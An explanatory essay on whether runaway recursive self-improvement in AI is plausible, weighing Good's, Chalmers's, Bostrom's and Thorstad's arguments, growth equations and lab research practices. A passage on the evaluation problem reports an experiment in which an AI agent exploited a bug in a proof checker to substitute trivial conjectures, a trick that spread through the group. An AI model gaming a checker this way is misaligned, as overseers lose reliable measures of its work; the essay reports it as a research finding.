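# Runaway recursive self-improvement in AI: what the scenario assumes and whether the assumptions are plausible

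## What a runaway scenario claims, and the assumptions it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability caused by this feedback. In a runaway scenario, the explosion continues until AI is vastly superhuman, meaning that it far exceeds the best people and organisations in nearly every cognitive field. Most versions of the scenario begin with human-level AI, which does most cognitive work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do.

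People have argued about runaway self-improvement since at least the early 1960s. It has become a practical question because AI companies now hand parts of their own research to the models they build. Evidence that this research is speeding up is not yet evidence of a runaway, because progress could be very fast for a year and then slow down well short of vastly superhuman AI.

### Good's argument

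The classic statement of the scenario is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations of the passage often omit.

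Good's passage describes a single step and leaves the repetition implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes it explicit: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its maker at the kind of work needed to build the next.

Good is right that a machine that beats every person at every intellectual task also beats every person at designing machines. But it doesn't follow that the next improvement will be large or quick, or that many more will come after it. A machine might design a successor that is 5 per cent better, which designs one that is 2 per cent better, and the improvements could level off a little above the starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to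 find or if some other input limits the loop. Good also started from a machine already far more capable than people, so he took for granted the progress from human-level AI to that point.

A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Medicine, among other fields, would "make giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In the later paper, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century.

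Missed dates suggest that the argument can't tell us when an explosion will happen, but they don't refute its claim that one would follow if such a machine were built. The word "runaway" became associated with the argument later. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway", and added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

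### One cycle in a present-day laboratory

Good pictured one machine designing its replacement. In a present-day AI company, the loop involves a whole research organisation, including its staff, many copies of a model and a large stock of chips. Compute is the amount of calculation those chips perform. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer or write research code.

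A cycle starts when a researcher, or a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs by itself), proposes a change, such as a different way of ordering the training data that might give the same results with less compute. Agents write the code and test the idea on small models, where a failed test uses little compute. If the saving appears, the team repeats the test at a larger scale, checks for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and adds the change to the training run for the company's next main model. Training a state-of-the-art model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI; fine-tuning it afterwards takes much less time. The company then uses the new model to work on the next proposal. The time one full cycle takes is called the generation time.

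OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the company's research into a similar series of six steps: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It warns that a failure at any one step can constrain the entire loop. OpenAI's agents now do a lot of the building but very little of the deciding, and people still set the priorities.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests each new release on a small version of the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and its researchers in choosing goals. *Recursive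 Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that nearly all of them likewise study improvement against a fixed outside standard. Very few study systems that also change the standard or the improvement process itself.

A new model can help the next cycle by being better at research and finding changes its predecessor would have missed. It can also help by needing less compute to run, so the same chips support more copies at once. Researchers track this improvement as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. As a simple yardstick, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

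Many recent mathematical models of the loop include only improvements in efficiency. Ord observes that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but each remains only as intelligent as before. He treats this as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Laboratories check whether a new model is better by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. A benchmark stops being useful once models score close to 100 per cent, which researchers call saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cunningham and colleagues use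 the Epoch index for their own estimates and say that both measures have flaws. They need a scale of this kind because their central quantity, the strength of what they call the core feedback loop, is how much capability the next generation of models gains for each unit gained by the generation before it.

### What counts as an explosion

Some disagreements about runaway AI arise only because people define terms differently. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached that point. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, so by his definition it is already happening. He also includes cases where the gains soon taper off.

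Writers use "intelligence explosion" even less consistently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for singular growth, in which AI capability goes to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or compute. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any case where the feedback makes progress "very fast". Good was also loose, defining "explosive" in a note to his 1962 essay as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

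An economist who rules out an intelligence explosion and a forecaster who expects one soon may make the same numerical predictions. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth will literally reach infinity. He says people who use models of such growth expect them to fit only until some limit takes over, and capability could still increase enormously before then. A forecast of infinite growth can therefore be wrong even if AI becomes vastly superhuman.

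Full automation of AI research is not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues criticize some writers for treating it as though it were. According to Forethought, progress speeds up when AI first takes over the work, but it may then slow again if the feedback is too weak.

### The seven assumptions

A full runaway, in its most ambitious form, needs all of the following.

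1. Human-level research ability leads further. AI that does research as well as skilled people must be able to produce AI that does it better, instead of levelling off near the people whose work it learned from.

2. Each gain pays for the next. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so every one of them has to add enough research ability to cover the higher price of its successor. Forethought puts the test as a question about doubling: if the research input doubles, does the output more than double?

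3. No other input binds. Research also takes chips, experiments, data and human judgement. Any of these can become a bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the others grow. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort as the rest speeds up, and compute to matter more as well.

4. The cycle keeps getting shorter. Three months of training is a short wait by the standards of the chip industry, where a new technology takes many months to reach the factories and a new factory takes years to build. Ord shows that singular growth is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Fast growth of a less extreme kind can survive a fixed cycle if the gain per cycle keeps rising.

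5. The ceiling lies far above people. A ceiling is a level of capability or efficiency at which improvement stops or nearly stops. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had none. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits.

6. All intelligence-limited tasks get solved. These are the tasks that only a lack of good enough thinking holds back. Data, time, materials, energy and permission are all to hand, and the task is possible.

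7. Training stays compatible with Earth's existing ecosystems. The electricity, water, land and minerals that go into training, and into the experiments and chips behind it, must leave the present living world able to carry on. Forethought reckons that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth. That is an estimate of what physics permits, and it leaves open how much land and sunlight would remain for anything else alive.

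The claims that AI would solve every task limited by intelligence and would spare ecosystems are about the outcome. AI could become vastly superhuman without doing either. Protecting ecosystems could also limit the growth itself, if governments refused to let power stations and chip factories expand beyond what ecosystems can withstand.

### Which tasks are intelligence-limited

Good happened to give a clear example. An early theorem-proving program had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal. It did so by noting that triangle AOB is congruent to triangle BOA, the same triangle with its two equal sides swapped. The problem statement already contained everything the proof required except this idea.

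Building a power line to a finished design is clearly not limited by intelligence. A cleverer engineer might have produced a better design, but building this one takes steel, crews and permits, which more thinking will not supply. Anthropic makes the same distinction about AI progress, which may turn out to be limited by the pace of chip fabrication or grid expansion "rather than intelligence itself".

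Progress in software security depends only partly on intelligence. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing. Finding such flaws had depended largely on attention and skill. The bottleneck then became patching them fast enough, and a patch does nothing until somebody has tested it and the owner of each affected machine has installed it. Many real goals are similar, so it usually makes more sense to ask which part of a task is limited by intelligence than whether the whole task is.

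The associate editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay added a note doubting that machines could solve every problem quickly. He wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them, and that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that no machine language can express. His example, psychical research, is a poor one, though that doesn't refute his general worry. The field has probably made no progress because there is nothing to find, in which case greater intelligence wouldn't help.

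The assumption is also empty if "good enough thinking" means whatever thinking would do the job, because every intelligence-limited task is then solvable by definition. It is informative only if it means that the most capable AI produced by a runaway would think that well and finish in a useful amount of time.

### Three versions of the scenario

In a short burst, AI takes over much of AI research and progress speeds up, but then harder problems or scarce inputs slow it down again. Forethought considers a similar future plausible, in which software drives rapid progress that slows after the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in compute. That would be a very large change but not a runaway, roughly equal by the essay's conversion to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

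In a long software-only acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up through many cycles while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed. A full runaway continues to vastly superhuman AI and, in its most ambitious form, solves every task limited by intelligence while leaving the ecosystems in place. It might happen through software improvements alone, or it might also involve improvements in chip design and then chip manufacturing, which Forethought expects to start more slowly and to have much more room to continue.

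| Assumption | Short burst | Long software-only acceleration | Full runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level research ability leads further | No; AI that speeds up part of the work is enough | Partly; more copies of human-level AI could supply the extra research | Yes, in nearly every field |
| Each gain pays for the next | No | Yes, from software alone | Yes, though better and more plentiful chips can share the load |
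| No other input binds | Only until the burst ends | Yes, with a nearly fixed stock of chips | Yes, or the scarce inputs must grow too |
| The cycle keeps getting shorter | No | Helps; larger gains per cycle could stand in for it | Helps; essential only for singular growth |
| The ceiling lies far above people | No; some headroom is enough | Partly; efficiency needs room for many doublings | Yes |
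| All intelligence-limited tasks get solved | No | No | Yes for the promised results, no for the growth |
| Training stays compatible with existing ecosystems | No; a burst can end before much new building | Mostly no; a fixed stock of chips adds little strain | Yes for a living world at the end, no for the growth unless governments enforce it |

The step from the software acceleration to the full runaway is bigger than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as skill at finding algorithmic savings, from the broad ones that most of the economy relies on. The loop needs only the narrow kind to continue, so a company's training costs could collapse year after year while its system gets little better at biology, law or running a business. Evidence from inside AI laboratories is mostly about code and experiments, so it bears far more directly on a software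 acceleration than on a full runaway.

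## The arguments for and against going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI

Good's argument is only a few sentences long, which makes it hard to tell which part a sceptic rejects. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) broke it into three premises. The first is that somebody will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that its makers, or the AI itself, will then improve it until it is more intelligent than any human. The third is that this more intelligent AI will go on to produce superintelligence, which Chalmers described as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

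Each premise includes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, so a reader could accept his argument without expecting a sudden burst of progress.

Engineers can get slightly past human level if they reach it by a method that they can extend a little further, such as training a larger model. Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the method need not work indefinitely, because a small extension is enough.

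Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence depends on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence reaches about ten times its starting level after two dozen generations. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the steps might shrink. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting level. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least a certain size. This answers the formal objection, but the argument still needs evidence that each step would be that large.

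Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated somebody who could design a computer from somebody who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, though plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. Proportionality may well hold for some distance above human level, but the Turing example can't show how far.

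### Effort against resistance

In Nick Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the steps can grow or shrink. He wrote the rate of improvement in intelligence (I) as optimisation power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R), or dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence.

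Once AI does most of the design work, O rises with I, and the outcome depends on how R changes. The table assumes that O is proportional to I.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | proportional to I² | Singular growth |
| stays the same | proportional to I | Exponential growth |
| rises with the square root of I | proportional to √I | Intelligence grows with the square of time: faster every year, by a shrinking percentage |
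| rises in proportion to I | constant | Linear growth |
| rises with the square of I | proportional to 1/I | Intelligence grows with the square root of time: ever slower, with no ceiling |

Bostrom thought falling recalcitrance was a real possibility. He supposed that machine capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with software gains and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But the effort was not constant, according to an economic estimate cited by Thorstad. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to use far more labour and money to sustain the doublings. Transistor counts are also a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became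 33 million times more intelligent. Singular growth therefore lacks the historical support that Bostrom claimed for it.

He also listed ways in which a young AI might easily improve, such as reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help but sees no reason why it should suddenly produce superintelligence. Developers have since done something similar by training models on much of the public internet, which made the models far more capable but did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

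Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out the case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and growth is only linear. To argue that recalcitrance would in fact be high, he looked at prediction, which most other skills depend on, and modelled an AI as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner starts with prior probabilities and updates them on data by a fixed rule. It can apply the rule more accurately until it does so perfectly, and it can calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it has learned anything. The remaining way to improve is to get more data, which it has to collect from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI can gain only so much by rewriting its own code.

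Any such limit may be very far off, which weakens this argument. Perfect Bayesian updating over a rich set of hypotheses takes far too much computation for any real machine, so real progress consists of better approximations, and these have been improving quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first published in June 2026, that the compute needed to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 on the same test has fallen roughly threefold a year. Designers can also build something like a better prior into a system by choosing its architecture and training, and an AI that does research could make those choices for its successor. Benthall himself says that his argument isn't decisive. Even if he is right that growth would be linear, linear growth eventually passes any given level, so his equation would rule out an explosion but not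 a slower rise to vastly superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the same question in terms of return on investment, asking how much more cognitive ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, while warning that the comparison proves nothing about AI. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. This raised k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. While k was below 1, each pull on the rod raised the neutron level to a new plateau. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes. A short burst of AI progress would resemble the pulls made while k was below 1.

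Yudkowsky sketched an argument for each range of k. It might be well below 1 because most computational problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so reinvested gains shrink to nothing. It might be slightly above 1 because the world economy, in which many clever people reinvest what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. He based the case for a k far above 1 on human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not getting steeply harder to find. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could make its own hardware larger and faster.

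The evolutionary record is better evidence than Chalmers's single example because it covers a long stretch of improvement. But it ends at human intelligence, and the difficulty of improving intelligence through natural selection needn't match the difficulty engineers will face in going further. Yudkowsky calls his own summary of the record "incredibly oversimplified". The record makes it less likely that returns collapse before human level. Above that level, the measured returns to AI research are more relevant.

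### Whether people mark a natural stopping point

Even with good returns, self-improvement could stop near human level if intelligence can't go much higher. Chalmers thought this unlikely, since human brains are probably nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

Human-level intelligence has no special place in theory either. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, which is a system's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could complete its calculations, but algorithms that approximate it improve as they get more computing time.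 The crude approximations are useless in practice because each equal improvement takes a rapidly growing amount of compute. The theory therefore leaves room for systems above human level but doesn't show a practical way to build them.

The best reason to suspect a stopping point is what Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls the abstraction barrier. Present models learn from concepts that people have already extracted from the world and written down. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on the same amount of text as today, but with only what people knew before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the ideas of calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, AI trained on human writing might become superhuman in speed and memory but remain limited to concepts people have already developed.

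Board games show that this barrier is not universal. In 2016, AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had begun by learning from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. That score would not have been possible if the best human play had been close to the best possible play. Chess programs have also far surpassed the best human players. But a program can practise a game millions of times without learning anything from people because games have fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an immediate, unarguable result, and few other activities have all three.

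Mathematics is a harder test because its problems vary far more. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but that can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, the best model's 2025 score would have been about 9 per cent on the rest.

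The problems come from so many specialities that few mathematicians, if any, could solve most of them alone. On this kind of task, AI seems to have crossed most of the range of individual human ability in fourteen months, with no sign of slowing near the top. The test can't measure how far AI has gone beyond that range. People wrote the problems and knew the answers, so a score near 100 per cent can show only that AI has caught up with the problem-setters as a group, whereas a chess or Go rating can keep rising for as long as stronger players appear. Genewein and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the test that AI can go further, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow put forward by OpenAI and several other new results.

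None of these crossings shows that AI will surpass people generally. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo as a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. A computer can quickly check success in Go and on FrontierMath, but no such check exists for choosing a research direction, running a company or deciding whether a medicine is worth developing. Genewein and colleagues also say that AI's achievements have mostly come from combining familiar ideas or exploring an existing field, rather than from creating a new way of thinking. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that a true test would be whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

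A runaway feedback loop also requires AI to improve at AI research itself. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go without getting any better at building Go programs. Mathematical skill is closer to what AI research requires, but it is still not the same as skill at the research.

### What speed, copying and shared learning add

An AI that thinks no better than a skilled person would still have large advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and direct sharing of experience. All six grow as compute becomes more plentiful, whereas faster computers help a human brain comparatively little.

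A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person does a year's thinking in under four days. Copying may matter even more. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years and produces one researcher, while a trained AI can be copied, with everything it has learned, as many times as there are chips to run the copies. The copies can also pool what they learn afterwards, in some cases by averaging the adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

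Whether this alone amounts to vast superiority depends on how much more AI can achieve by running more copies. Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to take perhaps a tenth of the time. For example, 30,000 experts working for ten years would do 300,000 person-years of work. Fitting that into one year would take 300,000 copies at human speed, or 30,000 at ten times human speed.

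Those numbers are not outlandish. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar by a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain from algorithms, and round the result down. If that growth continued for ten years, then for every instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people alive. Whether it will continue that long is very uncertain, particularly for spending, but running 300,000 copies would require only a small fraction of that increase.

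Turning those copies into a superhuman organisation is harder. Copies of one system tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may make the same mistake. Some problems also can't be split into parts that many workers can tackle at once. In Yudkowsky's scenario of collapsing returns, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one. He was probably right to treat this as an extreme case, since universities and companies do things that no single member could. But these organisations rely on specialists who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical models would gain by working together.

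Speed and copying would probably be enough to make AI vastly superior to humans at work that is easy to divide and check, such as much of programming and formal mathematics. Extending that conclusion to nearly every field requires showing either that individual systems would think better than humans or that groups of them could do without better individual thinking. Genewein and colleagues are more confident, and find it hard to argue that billions of fast human-level systems would not count as superintelligence.

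### Four routes up and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel. They use "human-level" to mean about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower starting point than most runaway scenarios assume.

Developers could try to get from human-level to vastly superhuman AI by continuing to scale, with more compute, bigger models and more data. They could also replace or substantially change the present method of training large neural networks. Many human-level systems could form a collective that is superhuman as a whole, such as a fully automated corporation or a market of specialised agents. A fourth route is recursive self-improvement. Besides improving code and chips, AI can produce better training data, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and letting the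 next model learn from the solution. A group of AI systems might also specialise, do the same work with fewer resources and use what it saves to grow.

They list seven obstacles to these routes. Developers may run out of good training data, or be unable to keep increasing the money, energy and chips they use. Research may get harder. Neural networks trained with current methods may prove inadequate, or the abstraction barrier may hold. Governments or the public may deliberately slow development. The last obstacle, which they call the evaluation problem, is less familiar and could interfere with any self-improving system.

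Recursive self-improvement requires a way to tell better versions of a system from worse ones. People can do this while they understand the work, but they can't mark the answers of a system well beyond them, and an automatic checker has faults that a capable system may find. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Selecting the next generation by the checker's scores would have favoured agents that used the trick.

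AI could help to write new tests and to watch for the kind of cheating that some of these agents did. Competition also keeps showing which version is better, which is how chess programs continue to improve far beyond human level. But nobody has a practical test of general ability that works above the human range. Without one, a self-improving AI might keep getting better at playing chess, speeding up chips and proving theorems while its other abilities drifted or got worse.

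Genewein and colleagues treat the strength of every obstacle as an open question. But they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when counting collectives as well as single systems. On this view, individual systems could still level off while their numbers and speed continue to grow.

### Thorstad's five objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate and keep growing fast until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He argues that defenders of this claim have not given good reason for much confidence in it, but he doesn't say that such growth is impossible.

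Thorstad first argues that anyone who forecasts many orders of magnitude of accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth usually slows. A well-known model from 1960, for example, extended world population growth along a hyperbolic curve and projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. This argument is fair against forecasts of growth that reaches infinity in finite time, but weaker against forecasts of slower growth. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he treats as slow for an intelligence explosion. Most people living through it would find that fast, and it would be enough for a runaway scenario if it lasted.

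Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI changes the supply of researchers. The chip industry took more than forty years to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would supply eighteen times as many artificial researchers in about fifteen months. Thorstad had anticipated something like this and answers that good ideas get harder to find no matter who does the research.

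His own example is less damaging than it sounds. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in the effort required means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of AI researchers, they could easily supply the extra effort. Drug discovery got harder much faster, and researchers would have to measure progress in AI research to find out which of the two fields it resembles.

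In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues more radically that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, lack it. He points to the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without modification, enabled humans to invent science and space rockets. Once researchers find the algorithm, Byrnes expects human-level AI to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might then take 0 to 30 person-years of work.

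One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the algorithm already. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but notes that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. If language models find the algorithm first, he argues, they will have been one more research tool, and the danger afterwards will be the same.

Byrnes's strongest evidence is the brain, which shows that an efficient algorithm for human-level intelligence exists. It can't show that the same algorithm goes far beyond human level, or that the remaining work is as small as he guesses. He also predicts that language models will never found and run a billion-dollar company by themselves, which readers can use to check part of his view. If he is right, Thorstad is measuring the wrong pool of ideas. But as Byrnes himself says, his route doesn't need recursive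 self-improvement, so it supports the possibility of vastly superhuman AI more than it supports runaway feedback.

Thorstad next points to bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, the program becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI also involves steps that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials and building factories. Yudkowsky offers the natural reply that an intelligent system looks for a way around whatever obstructs it, whereas a uranium pile doesn't try to push out the absorbing rod an engineer puts into it. The system might design experiments that need less compute, or buy computing elsewhere. This is a reason to expect fewer bottlenecks than a fixed list suggests, though it doesn't guarantee that every bottleneck can be avoided. Even a tenfold speed-up is compatible with a short burst of rapid improvement.

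Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce a lot of heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but argues that they probably lie far above what the human brain can do. These claims are compatible, because chip-making can slow down long before AI reaches those limits. Even then, better algorithms can get more out of existing chips.

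The most direct objection to the evidence from games is that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

However, how fast progress appears depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points above another is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a given opponent. Thorstad can fairly answer that nobody knows which scale matches the ability to design better AI, and he invites his opponents to propose one. But the supposedly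 slow gains were enough to put programs far ahead of every human player. Those gains depended on exponentially growing compute, and a software-only acceleration would need better algorithms to substitute for that growth.

### Chollet's argument from environment and civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that developers use to test reasoning, argued against the idea of a self-improving mind in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body, environment and set of problems, so it makes little sense to increase it without limit in isolation. A human brain that grew up without human culture would achieve very little, because most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole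 improves itself, rather than any single brain, and that it has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion because each advance makes the next one harder.

Several of Chalmers's critics had raised similar worries about bodies and culture. Chalmers replied that if these things are essential, AI can have them too, since developers can give it a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models make his reply look more plausible than it did in 2012, because they start out with a large part of civilisation's written record and can use many of its tools. The brain must also contribute something to human intelligence, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a human household doesn't learn physics. As Yudkowsky noted, human civilisation has never been able to improve the brains that run it, which makes its history an uncertain guide to a civilisation that could.

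Chollet's argument is strongest where an AI would need knowledge that civilisation doesn't yet have, because someone then has to get it from the world. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the abstraction barrier. They argue that an AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions take to run, the organisms to grow and the machinery to operate. If further progress in AI depends on such discoveries, intelligence could continue to rise well past the human level, but only about as fast as experimental science allows.

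## Checking whether research returns enough to keep accelerating

AI research can keep speeding up even while ideas get harder to find, provided that each improvement adds research capacity faster than the work gets harder. Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economies grew at a fairly steady rate in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. For AI research, the equation is:

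dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast, because people repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

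Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so these industries have to keep adding researchers just to maintain their growth.

### When AI does the research

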